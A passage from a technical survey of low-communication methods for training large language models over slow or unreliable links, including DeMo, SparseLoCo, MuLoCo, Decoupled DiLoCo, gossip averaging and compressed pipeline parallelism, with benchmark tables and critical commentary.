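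Zheng and colleagues instead used AdamS, an Adam-like optimizer that reacts less to sudden large gradients, and picked the entries by a running average rather than by the latest gradient alone. Their method, SCAPE, sends 10% or 1% of the entries at every step. On models of 345 and 500 million parameters, its losses stayed close to those of uncompressed AdamW. On 32 chips of a supercomputer, sending 1% cut the training time of the larger model by 43%. Training time fell much less than the amount of data sent because the chips still do the same computing.

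### DeMo

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, combined top-k with a form of error feedback that needs no extra memory. The name is short for decoupled momentum optimization, and the method belongs to a family that the start-up Nous Research calls DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet). Each training step has five parts:

1. Every worker computes a gradient from its own share of the batch and adds it to its own momentum, a slowly fading total of past gradients.
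2. The worker cuts each momentum matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image files also use. The transform turns the 4,096 numbers in a block into the strengths of 4,096 fixed wave patterns.
3. The worker sends the k largest strengths from each block, with their positions.
4. The worker subtracts all or part of what it has sent from its momentum. Whatever remains there waits for a later step.
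5. All workers average the strengths, reverse the transform and apply the same update. The usual version takes only the sign of each result, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

The subtraction is essential because without it, the same patterns stay largest and the workers keep sending nearly the same message. Subtracting a fifth of the sent values worked better than subtracting all of them.

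DeMo's workers always have identical parameters and differ only in their momentum, whereas DiLoCo's workers share one outer momentum but have different parameters until they merge them. Keeping the parameters identical requires an exchange at every step, so DeMo reduces communication only by making each message small.

Peng and colleagues trained a model of about 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Ordinary training with AdamW sent 2,417 megabytes per step. DeMo with k = 16 sent 55 megabytes, 44 times less, and scored 47% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against 43% for AdamW. With k = 2, it sent 6.9 megabytes and scored 44%. At the same precision and H = 500, DiLoCo would average even less, 4.8 megabytes per step, but would send the data in bursts of 2,417 megabytes.

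DeMo's lead over AdamW is doubtful. For the full runs, Peng and colleagues took AdamW's learning rate from published recommendations instead of tuning it. When Sarfi and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tuned both optimizers on a 512-million-parameter model, AdamW reached a lower loss (2.69) than DeMo (2.83). They also found that the cosine transform adds little once the matrices are split into blocks (2.83 with it, 2.87 without). Removing both the blocks and the transform raised the loss to 3.48.

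### SparseLoCo

The competing method is SparseLoCo, from the start-up Covenant AI and academic researchers in Montreal. It combines DiLoCo's long intervals with top-k, quantization and error feedback. Worker i trains as in DiLoCo and ends the interval with parameters θᵢ. The outer step is then:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

aᵢ = β × eᵢ(old) + Δᵢ

mᵢ = Q(Top-k(aᵢ))

eᵢ(new) = aᵢ − mᵢ

θ(new) = θ − η × (average of all mᵢ)

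Here Δᵢ is the pseudo-gradient and eᵢ is the stored remainder, which is multiplied by β = 0.95 each round. Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block of 4,096, and Q rounds them to 2 bits. The worker sends only the result, mᵢ.

SparseLoCo works because these equations omit DiLoCo's outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues first tried compressing DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients with top-k and error feedback without changing anything else. This raised the loss of a 178-million-parameter model from 2.97 to 3.30. They attribute the increase to the momentum, which keeps repeating the few large entries it has received until they dominate the update. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.91 with equally sparse messages.

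When a worker sends very little, the stored remainder eᵢ can replace DiLoCo's outer momentum because it is nearly the same quantity, a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients. In a test at 512 million parameters, removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. The loss was 2.761 when each worker instead kept its own momentum and deleted the largest entries from it after every round. Sending more can make SparseLoCo worse, because if a worker sends everything, no remainder is left and the method becomes DiLoCo without outer momentum.

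### The 146-fold compression

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for the largest SparseLoCo run so far, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each worker kept 64 of every 4,096 entries. A position among 4,096 takes 12 bits, since 2^12 = 4,096, and each value took 2 bits.

- Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits.
- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits.
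- Compression: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146.

Each message was 73 times smaller than one carrying 16-bit gradients, which developers often use. The workers also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than with a 32-bit exchange at every step, or 2,200 times lower than with a 16-bit one.

Sending one entry in 64 and cutting each from 32 bits to 2 compresses the message by less than a factor of 64 × 16 = 1,024, because the message must also include the entries' positions, which take up six-sevenths of it. The theoretical minimum for these settings is 7.36 bits per position, which would raise the compression factor to about 219. Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this minimum took too much extra processing, but Sarfi and colleagues describe a scheme that comes within 0.6 bits of the minimum for similar settings with negligible overhead.

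### SparseLoCo against DiLoCo and AdamW

Sarfi and colleagues ran their main comparison on a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers, 10 billion tokens and H = 15. The last column is the number of messages times their size.

| Method | Loss | Size of one message | Messages | Total sent per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data parallelism | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
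| DeMo | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 128 of 4,096 entries | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 32 of 4,096 entries | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

SparseLoCo with 128 entries sent one-thirtieth as much data as DiLoCo and almost matched AdamW. By the loss-to-compute conversion used for DiLoCo above, it would need roughly 8% more compute to match AdamW, while DiLoCo would need about 70% more. Rounding the values to 2 bits did not hurt the model here, but rounding to 1 bit raised the loss to 4.79. SparseLoCo also works with Streaming DiLoCo's fragments. Splitting a 1-billion-parameter model into three parts cut the peak message size to a third and left the loss at 2.51.

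Longer intervals need fuller messages. These are the losses for the same model with eight workers, where AdamW reaches 2.69:

| Entries sent of each 4,096 | H = 15 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| 64 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
| 128 | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| 256 | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 512 | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| 1,024 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| All (DiLoCo) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |

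The 64-entry setting that gives the 146-fold figure does better than DiLoCo at H = 15 but clearly worse at H = 50. A developer therefore can't multiply the strongest compression from one experiment by the longest interval from another and expect the quality that either experiment achieved.

For a given amount of traffic, short intervals with very sparse messages seem to give a lower loss than long intervals with fuller ones. Sending 64 entries every 15 steps cuts traffic about 2,200-fold and gives a loss of 2.74, while sending 256 entries every 50 steps cuts it about 1,800-fold and gives 2.79. However, Sarfi and colleagues tuned their settings for the 15-step interval and reused them for the longer ones, so part of the difference may come from tuning.

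SparseLoCo reduces the penalty for using more workers but does not remove it. With 32 workers and H = 50, its best loss was 2.88, compared with 2.93 for DiLoCo. By the same conversion, SparseLoCo used about 4 times the compute AdamW would need to reach the same loss, and DiLoCo used about 6 times.

The largest model in these controlled tests had 2 billion parameters. With 16 workers and H = 50, AdamW reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo 2.36 and DiLoCo 2.37. SparseLoCo's loss was just 0.01 lower than DiLoCo's, but it sent only a sixteenth of the entries, and that saving in traffic matters more for training over the internet.

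### MuLoCo

Another way to limit the damage is to produce updates that lose less when averaged and compressed. MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon instead of AdamW as the inner optimizer. Muon evens out the directions in each inner update, so no single step or worker dominates the result. Thérien and colleagues measured the angles between the averaged pseudo-gradient and the one a single worker would have produced. The two were more closely aligned with Muon, and the alignment declined more slowly as they added workers. Evening out the directions only when the updates are merged is not a substitute. When Horoi and colleagues used an approximate version of Muon as the outer optimizer, the loss was 3.4% higher than with their own IsoLoCo.

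MuLoCo had a lower loss than DiLoCo at every level of quantization and sparsification in the 416-million-parameter tests. It also needs less memory because it stores three copies of the parameters instead of four. But extreme sparsity hurt both methods badly, even with error feedback. Thérien and colleagues concluded that sending every entry in 2 bits was more attractive than sending only the largest 5–10%, after counting the extra data needed to send those entries' positions. Their top-k version kept DiLoCo's outer momentum, which may explain why sparsity did much more harm in their tests than in SparseLoCo.

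Thérien and colleagues then trained models of 15 billion parameters, without compression, at H = 30. The benchmark column averages seven standard tests.

| Method, 15 billion parameters | Loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data parallelism | 1.887 | 66.2% |
| Muon, data parallelism | 1.864 | 66.8% |
| DiLoCo, 16 workers | 1.906 | 65.7% |
| MuLoCo, 16 workers | 1.917 | 65.9% |

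The benchmark scores are nearly equal, which is encouraging for training on 16 workers with either method. On loss, however, MuLoCo lost its advantage over DiLoCo. Its loss was 2.8% worse than that of its own data-parallel version, while DiLoCo's was 1.0% worse. The comparison isn't entirely fair to MuLoCo, because MuLoCo used a larger batch and the team extrapolated all the settings from smaller models. Even so, MuLoCo's superiority at large scale remains unproven.

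### Downloading everyone else's message

The sum of the workers' top-k messages becomes less sparse as the number of workers grows. In an ordinary all-reduce, all workers send numbers for the same parameters, so they can add them up along the way and pass on a single total. With top-k, each worker picks its own entries. If 20 workers each send 64 entries from a block of 4,096, the total can contain up to 1,280 entries, and with enough workers it is hardly sparse. Each SparseLoCo worker therefore downloads all the other workers' messages separately and adds them up itself.

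For a 72-billion-parameter model, one message at the 146-fold setting is about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes uncompressed. A worker uploads it once, to an online storage service that passes it on. With 20 workers, each must download 19 such messages, or about 37 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes at the average American download speed. (Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds for the whole exchange, over links limited to 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. The download alone would take ten minutes at that speed, so the figures fit only if the limits were in megabytes.)

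In an all-reduce with 4-bit numbers, each worker would download about 72 gigabytes, regardless of the number of workers. With more than about 38 workers, SparseLoCo at this setting therefore still requires less upload than the all-reduce, but not less download. With 1,000 workers, SparseLoCo would require each to download 2 terabytes per exchange, which would take 14 hours on the same home connection.

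## Coping with slow, failing and mismatched machines

In ordinary DiLoCo, workers can't begin the next round until the slowest has finished, however small the messages are. A slow worker is called a straggler. Suppose five workers take 80 inner steps between exchanges, and four of them need one second per step while the fifth needs 15. The four fast workers finish in 80 seconds and then wait nearly 19 minutes. On average, the five machines spend only about a quarter of the time computing, and the fast workers would make faster progress without the fifth.

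Missing workers can be worse than slow ones. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* explains that a single broken link can abort an all-reduce, which the workers must then restart. If each worker is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, a group of eight is complete 92% of the time, but a group of 100 only 37%. A company can limit the problem by buying identical chips and housing them together, but a project that pools hardware from many owners has to accept different chips, uneven connections and people who switch their machines off.

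The largest companies have the same difficulty because they use so many chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026) keeps training with whichever workers are available. Each worker, which Google calls a "learner", is a whole data-parallel cluster. The workers do not wait for each other. They send their updates to a central synchronizer, which holds the shared model and the outer momentum and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. As in Streaming DiLoCo, the model is split into fragments, here 24 of roughly equal size. One fragment is due for synchronization at each step, so each fragment is due every 24 steps.

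*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the exchange of a fragment as follows:

1. Every worker keeps taking inner steps. After each one, it tells the synchronizer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for reports from a minimum number of workers, the quorum. Google usually set the quorum at one.
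3. The synchronizer waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more workers can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from every worker that has reported and computes a weighted average of their pseudo-gradients. Absent workers get a weight of zero.
5. It takes the usual outer step and sends out the new fragment. The workers replace their own version with it and carry on.

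The grace window uses time that would otherwise go to waste. An exchange can last for two inner steps without holding anyone up, so the spare time is

2 × (time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

If a step takes 1 second, reaching a quorum takes 0.3 seconds and synchronization takes 0.9 seconds, there are 0.8 seconds to spare. The synchronizer can use most of that time to wait for slower machines.

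The weights depend on how much each worker has done:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

If two workers use the same batch size and one completes 24 steps while the other completes 12, the slower one gets half the faster one's weight. A worker that completes all 24 steps with batches half the size gets only a quarter, because it has processed half as many tokens and the formula also discounts progress made in small batches as less reliable.

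Google also changed the averaging so that it no longer shrinks the update. For most of the model, the synchronizer averages the lengths and the directions of the pseudo-gradients separately. With 16 workers and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

After a short interruption, a worker resumes from its old copy of the model and gets fresh fragments in the normal cycle. After a long one, it copies the parameters and optimizer values from a healthy worker. It stores any fragments that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards. The other workers continue training throughout.

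### Simulated failures

Google used roughly a thousand real chips for these experiments and simulated the rest. A program generated a timeline of failures on the assumption that each chip fails once a year. Every failure removed a whole group of chips for a random period, and rearranging the remaining chips took tens of seconds. From this timeline the team calculated goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training:

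| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 workers | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 workers | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Elastic data parallelism drops failed chips and continues with the rest, but the whole cluster has to pause while it reconfigures. With Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected worker pauses. Eight workers with a total of 1.2 million chips therefore reach 88% goodput, the same as a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips.

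A chart in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares the method's 88% with 27% for data parallelism without elasticity. The fairer comparison is with the 58% for elastic data parallelism. The advantage also depends on the failure rate, which the team chose arbitrarily and calls aggressive. If each chip failed once every eight years, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have failures as often as the simulated cluster of 150,000, where elastic data parallelism already reaches 88%.

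To find out whether the interruptions harm the model, Google trained real models according to the simulated timeline and reduced the batch whenever simulated chips dropped out. These are the average benchmark scores of a 5-billion-parameter model after 1 trillion tokens:

| Method | Simulated failures | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic data parallelism | none | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic data parallelism | 1.2 million chips | 69.7 | 59.4 |
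| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | none | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The differences are small and show no consistent direction. A mixture-of-experts model also scored about the same with and without failures. Fine-tuning the 5-billion-parameter models gave more varied results. The model Google had trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and simulated failures scored higher than the data-parallel model on grade-school mathematics (28.7 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4).

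Google also compared three model sizes without failures, using eight workers and much less text, about 13 to 16 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

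The two methods perform equally well on text at every model size, but Decoupled DiLoCo does slightly worse on vision, where the Google team also considers them equal. It scored lower on all seven vision benchmarks with the 5-billion-parameter model and on six of them with the 9-billion-parameter model. Longer training seems to remove the deficit. The 5-billion-parameter model no longer showed it after 1 trillion tokens, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored higher with Decoupled DiLoCo (52.1 against 50.6).

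### Distant, mixed and temporary hardware

Google tested the method over real long-distance links by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers in four regions of the United States. Douillard gives the bandwidth between regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as with all eight workers in one data center, because each exchange fitted within a single computing step. Data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls that comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning to use data parallelism would have reserved more bandwidth. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 198 gigabits per second with data parallelism and 0.84 with Decoupled DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers.

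The test of mixed hardware also used real chips. Four workers ran on Google's TPU v5p and four on its TPU v6e (the paper's main text has v5e instead). The slowest worker was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team artificially varied the speeds by another 10%. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with three settings:

| Setting | Goodput | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
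| Wait for all eight workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchronizer usually merged just one worker's work at a time, and the model's quality dropped badly. Waiting at most one step was enough to restore it.

In another experiment, Google added spare computing power partway through training. Four workers trained a 2-billion-parameter model throughout, while up to 12 others joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. The total amount of computing was fixed, and the extra workers were available for half of it. Doubling the number of workers during those periods cut training time by 25%, the most possible, since half the work then took half as long. With data parallelism, the same extra hardware made training 2% slower, because all workers had to stop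 while new ones received the model, and averaging gradients over longer distances was slower. Benchmark scores hardly changed with either method. A company could therefore use chips that are idle only at night, which would be of little use to a conventional training run.

### Updates that arrive late

In Decoupled DiLoCo, workers that are running receive each fragment about every 24 steps, so they never fall far behind. In a fully asynchronous system, a coordinator applies each worker's update as soon as it arrives, and a slow worker's update may be badly out of date. An update's staleness is the number of outer steps since its worker received the model. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) ran five workers that needed between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest supplied 58% of all updates, while the two slowest together supplied 12%, with average staleness of 14.4 and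 16.5 outer steps.

Stale updates can correct the same error twice. Suppose a parameter is 10 and should be 7. Two workers start from 10, and each computes a change of -3. The faster worker reports first, and the value becomes 7. The slower worker then reports the same change, and the value falls to 4. Outer momentum carries the mistake into later steps.

One remedy is to give old updates less weight. In Shah and Sun (2026), in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, the weight of an update falls smoothly with its staleness, τ, and reaches zero at 32:

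weight = ½ × (1 + cos(π × τ ÷ 32)) × e^(−0.2 × τ)

An update keeps 17% of its strength at a staleness of 8 and 2% at a staleness of 16. The method also replaces DiLoCo's outer optimizer with Adam. With a 1-billion-parameter model and a staleness of 8, DiLoCo's usual outer optimizer ended at a loss of 241, far worse than random guessing (10.8). The new method reached 7.20 after tuning, but switching off the usual optimizer's momentum gave 7.56, so most of the improvement seems to come from avoiding momentum. Adam also divides updates by their typical recent size, which cancels out any weight they all share, so the staleness formula can help only when some updates are older than others. The runs were very short and all the losses remained high, so the results are weak evidence about fully trained models.

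HeLoCo, a method by Al Asif and colleagues, corrects late updates instead of shrinking them. It uses the outer momentum to predict where the shared model will move next and starts each worker from there. When a worker's update arrives, HeLoCo compares the part for each weight matrix with the current momentum. It leaves that part unchanged if the two point in similar directions, removes some of the opposing movement if they conflict, and turns the part slightly towards the momentum if they are nearly perpendicular.

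HeLoCo worked well when only one of five workers was slow. With four workers at 1 second per step and one at 15, its loss was 6.66, compared with 6.62 for synchronous DiLoCo on the same amount of data. When both trained for the same amount of time, HeLoCo's loss was 22% lower. With one fast worker and four slow ones, its loss was 7.64 on the same amount of data, and it had no advantage for equal training time either. Discarding very old updates may be better than correcting them. Giving slower workers fewer inner steps evened out their contributions and cut the average staleness to about 4, but did not consistently improve the model. All these tests used models of only 15 million parameters.

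Slow links can also make updates stale if workers keep training during a transfer. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping two versions of the shared model. Workers train from one version while the averaged update from the other is in transit. In tests with up to 16 workers and 500 million parameters, LACCO did better than earlier methods that overlap a whole interval of training with communication. It does not yet deal with stragglers or failures.

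### Gossip: averaging without a center

Decoupled DiLoCo depends on a central synchronizer that every worker can reach and trust. Google can run one on its own reliable machines, but an open project may not want its run to depend on a single operator. Gossip methods don't need a synchronizer. In each round, workers form random pairs, and each pair averages its parameters. If four workers hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 12, one round might produce 4, 8, 4 and 8, which are much closer to the overall average of 6. With many workers, each round roughly halves the squared distance from the average. If one exchange fails, the workers' parameters end up slightly further apart, but nothing has to be restarted.

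*NoLoCo* (2025) tested pairwise averaging on models of up to 6.8 billion parameters. Training converged up to 4% faster than with DiLoCo, and steps were four times as fast over links of 100 megabits per second. The later *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, from Pluralis Research, examines how much of the averaging workers need to wait for. It divides the work into two parts:

- In the background, workers average their parameters from the last outer step. Meanwhile, each one continues training from its own parameters.
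- At the end of the interval, workers can also average their new pseudo-gradients. This part is blocking, which means that they stop training until it finishes.

Each worker then applies its pseudo-gradient to the parameters averaged in the background. Suppose two workers start the interval at 8 and 9, which average 8.5, and end it at 7 and 7.5. If they skip the blocking part and use a plain outer step, they add their changes of −1 and −1.5 to 8.5 and get 7.5 and 7. Their values still differ, but neither worker has waited, and neither update is stale because each worker trained from its own latest parameters.

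The Pluralis team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens with eight workers and H = 100. The perplexities come from real training, but the utilization figures for 200-megabit-per-second links come from a simulation.

| Method | Averaged in the background | Averaged while waiting | Perplexity | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | nothing | all workers, every step | 14.85 | 1% |
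| DiLoCo | nothing | all workers | 15.52 | 53% |
| No blocking | all workers | nothing | 15.91 | 100% |
| Partial blocking | all workers | pairs | 15.60 | 66% |
| Pairs only | pairs | pairs | 15.83 | 66% |

Removing the blocking part raises perplexity from 15.52 to 15.91. Making up that difference would take about 20% more computing, by the loss-to-compute conversion used for DiLoCo, but the change is worthwhile because utilization nearly doubles. The team estimates that training on 1 trillion tokens would take 16 weeks without blocking and 29 weeks with DiLoCo. At 100 megabits per second, however, the background transfer takes longer than the computation, so utilization without blocking falls to 56%.

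The versions that average among all workers in the background still use an all-reduce. Only the version that uses pairs throughout avoids it completely, but its model quality suffers most as the group grows. After 10 billion tokens, its perplexity was 0.7 above DiLoCo's with eight workers (19.37 against 18.65) and 2.3 above it with 16 workers and the same total batch (22.24 against 19.99). Information needs more rounds to spread through a larger group, so the copies drift further apart. In the simulation, this version was also the only one that lost no utilization when 5% of exchanges failed. Avoiding any central point therefore improves reliability but lowers model quality, and the loss grows with the number of workers.

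### Larger groups and other makers' chips

None of these experiments combined chips from different makers. Google's mixed test used two generations of its own chips with the same software, and the team adjusted the number of chips per worker to make up for differences in memory, which the owner of a single gaming card can't do. Scattered hardware could easily differ in speed by a factor of ten, which is closer to the tiny HeLoCo tests than to Google's.

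Google's weighting formula would also need to change for a group like this. A worker that keeps pace by using batches a tenth of the normal size would get one-hundredth of the normal weight. Ten such workers would process as many tokens as one large worker but have only a tenth of its influence, so most of their computing would go to waste.

Large groups are equally untested. Decoupled DiLoCo had at most 16 workers. With a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated failures at 1.2 million chips, going from eight workers to 16 lowered the text average from 55.4 to 53.9 and the vision average from 36.6 to 35.1. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this loss. Horoi and colleagues used up to 128 workers, but all of them trained in step. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) attributes part of the penalty for adding workers to the small batch each one receives,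 which makes its optimizer's running averages less accurate. A group of several hundred home computers would have this problem along with stragglers, failures and very unequal chips, and no experiment has yet measured their combined effect.

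## Splitting one model across many small machines

Every method described so far gives each worker a complete copy of the model, which rules out most small machines. The 1,120 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model break down as follows:

| What the worker stores | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for computing | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| A more precise copy of the parameters | 4 | 280 GB |
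| Adam's two running figures | 8 | 560 GB |

An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the model would take 47 of them. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which is also too little. The card can hold a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters and the server one of about 40 billion, before counting the intermediate results of the computation. Engineers can move the high-precision copy of the weights and Adam's running averages to ordinary computer memory, which leaves 280 gigabytes on the chips. That fits easily on the server but is still about 12 times the gaming card's memory.

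Small machines can take part in training a large model if each stores only a few layers, as in pipeline parallelism. Long (2024) estimates in *Decentralized Training Looms* that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes with 2-byte numbers. Gradients and optimizer values bring the total to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card. The model has 80 layers, so 80 cards could train it together if they could pass their results along fast enough.

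### What the machines send each other

In a pipeline over the internet, each machine holds one stage, which is a layer or several consecutive layers. A training step works like this:

1. The first stage turns each token of the batch into a list of numbers, called activations, and sends them to the second stage.
2. Each later stage runs its own layers on what it receives and sends on the result. The last stage computes the loss.
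3. The last stage calculates how the loss would change if each of its incoming activations changed. It sends these activation gradients back to the stage before it.
4. Each earlier stage uses them to compute the gradients of its own parameters, and sends activation gradients further back.
5. Every stage updates its own parameters.

Activations and their gradients have to cross every link between stages at every step. DiLoCo's workers can train alone for 500 steps because each has a whole model, but a stage of a split model can't, because without its neighbors it has no input and no loss to learn from.

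The amount of data sent between machines depends on the number of tokens and the model's width (the number of activations per token), but not directly on the number of parameters. Larger batches don't help, since they increase computing and traffic in the same proportion. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a model with a width of 5,120. One sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 5,120 activations, or 671 million bits at 32 bits each, which take 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. In the team's training run, a typical contributor's machine needed 0.28 seconds to compute its part.

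### SWARM and the square-cube law

A simple chain of home computers would also stop whenever one failed. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) solves this by giving each stage to several machines. Each batch goes to any available machine in the next stage, faster machines get more batches, and a batch can take another route if a machine drops out. The SWARM team trained a model with 1 billion parameters, shared across several layers, on T4s (older, cheap data-center chips) connected at less than 200 megabits per second.

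SWARM also relies on a favorable scaling rule, the square-cube law. A layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, and its forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 24d². The message contains only d numbers per token. Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, which leaves twice as much time to send each byte. (If the number of tokens grows along with the width, traffic grows with the square and computing with the cube, hence the name.)

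The last column below gives the bandwidth a machine needs to send its activations as fast as it computes them. It assumes one layer per machine, 32-bit activations and 50 trillion operations per second, a plausible speed for a good gaming card.

| Width | Parameters per layer | Operations per token | Message per token | Bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 50 million | 0.1 billion | 8 KB | 33 Gbit/s |
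| 4,096 | 201 million | 0.4 billion | 16 KB | 16 Gbit/s |
| 8,192 | 805 million | 1.6 billion | 33 KB | 8 Gbit/s |
| 16,384 | 3.2 billion | 6.4 billion | 66 KB | 4 Gbit/s |

The law helps, but not enough for home connections. Even at a width of 16,384, about that of Llama 3 405B, the card would need about 70 times the average American upload speed. Putting four layers on each machine would cut the requirement by another factor of four, but memory limits how many layers fit. A single layer of that width takes about 52 gigabytes with its gradients and optimizer values, so a gaming card can train it only by moving most of that data to ordinary memory. *SENTINEL* (2026) also describes ordinary SWARM as slow because of its bandwidth needs.

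### Confining activations to a subspace

Activations are harder to compress than parameter gradients because error feedback doesn't work for them and every later layer computes from the distorted values. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the paper's test with an eight-layer model, training failed to converge with top-k or low-rank compression by a factor of 100. It also failed with quantization, which can shrink 16-bit numbers by at most a factor of 16.

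Pluralis Research's method, first published as Protocol Models, changes the model so that fewer numbers can describe its activations exactly. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer multiplies each of its results by a projection matrix, then adds it to a running total. If the rows of all these matrices lie in the same small subspace, everything the layers add lies there too.

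Suppose the model has a width of 4 and the subspace consists of all multiples of (1, 2, 0, 2). A token starts as (5, 1, 7, 3). One layer adds (2, 4, 0, 4) and the next adds (−1, −2, 0, −2), giving (6, 3, 7, 5). The sender subtracts the starting values, which leaves (1, 2, 0, 2), and sends the single number 1. The receiver has the token's identity and the same table of starting values, so it can rebuild (6, 3, 7, 5) exactly.

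In general, let X be the activations, T the fixed starting values for each token and position, and U a matrix whose k columns are the shared directions:

message = (X − T) × U

X = message × Uᵀ + T

With a width of 4,096 and k = 40, the message is 102 times smaller. The machines send activation gradients back in the same compressed form. The compression drops the part of the gradient outside the subspace, but the projection matrices would have canceled that part anyway. About every 500 steps, the machines adjust the shared directions slightly to fit the gradients better.

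The messages lose no information, but the restriction could still make the model worse. Ramasinghe and colleagues expected little harm because projection matrices tend towards a few dominant directions even in ordinary training. They found the same pattern in finished Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Phi models. They also trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. It reached a perplexity of 12.53 with the restriction and 12.61 without it. This is good evidence for small models, but the restriction could still harm a much larger model trained for longer.

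*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) calls the method intrusive because it constrains the weights, modifies the AdamW optimizer and adds a fixed offset at each stage. Avraham and colleagues have since removed the need for a special optimizer. They store each projection matrix as a small trainable matrix multiplied by the shared directions, which keeps the projection matrix in the subspace. Pluralis also has a method for adapting existing open models without changing their architecture. It runs more than 40 times as fast as uncompressed training over links of about 200 megabits per second.

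### From rented servers to volunteers

In their largest experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 Nvidia L4s, low-end data-center chips. They divided the model into 32 stages of one layer each and spread the stages over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia. No two neighboring stages were in the same region, and the links carried 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training was as fast as with the same number of chips in a single region, where links carried at least 16 gigabits per second, and the loss followed the same curve. Without compression, training over the long-distance links was 13 times slower.

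This was a real test of slow links, but other conditions made it easier. The chips were identical and ran in cloud servers, and slow chips like the L4 leave more time for each transfer.

Pluralis tried the method with volunteers in September 2025, in a run called Node0-7.5B. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that 303 active participants trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, many of them over connections below 100 megabits per second. In just over three weeks, the model processed 36 billion tokens and reached a loss of 2.75, close to that of a centralized run. That is at most 20,000 tokens per second, and only about 5 tokens per parameter.

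The bigger difficulty was keeping machines with the same stage in sync. They averaged their gradients at every step, using PowerSGD to compress the messages 64-fold, and all had to wait for the exchange to finish. Exchanges often failed, and some machines averaged with only 10% of the others. Snewin's team let training continue anyway and averaged some of the parameters every five steps to limit how far the copies drifted apart.

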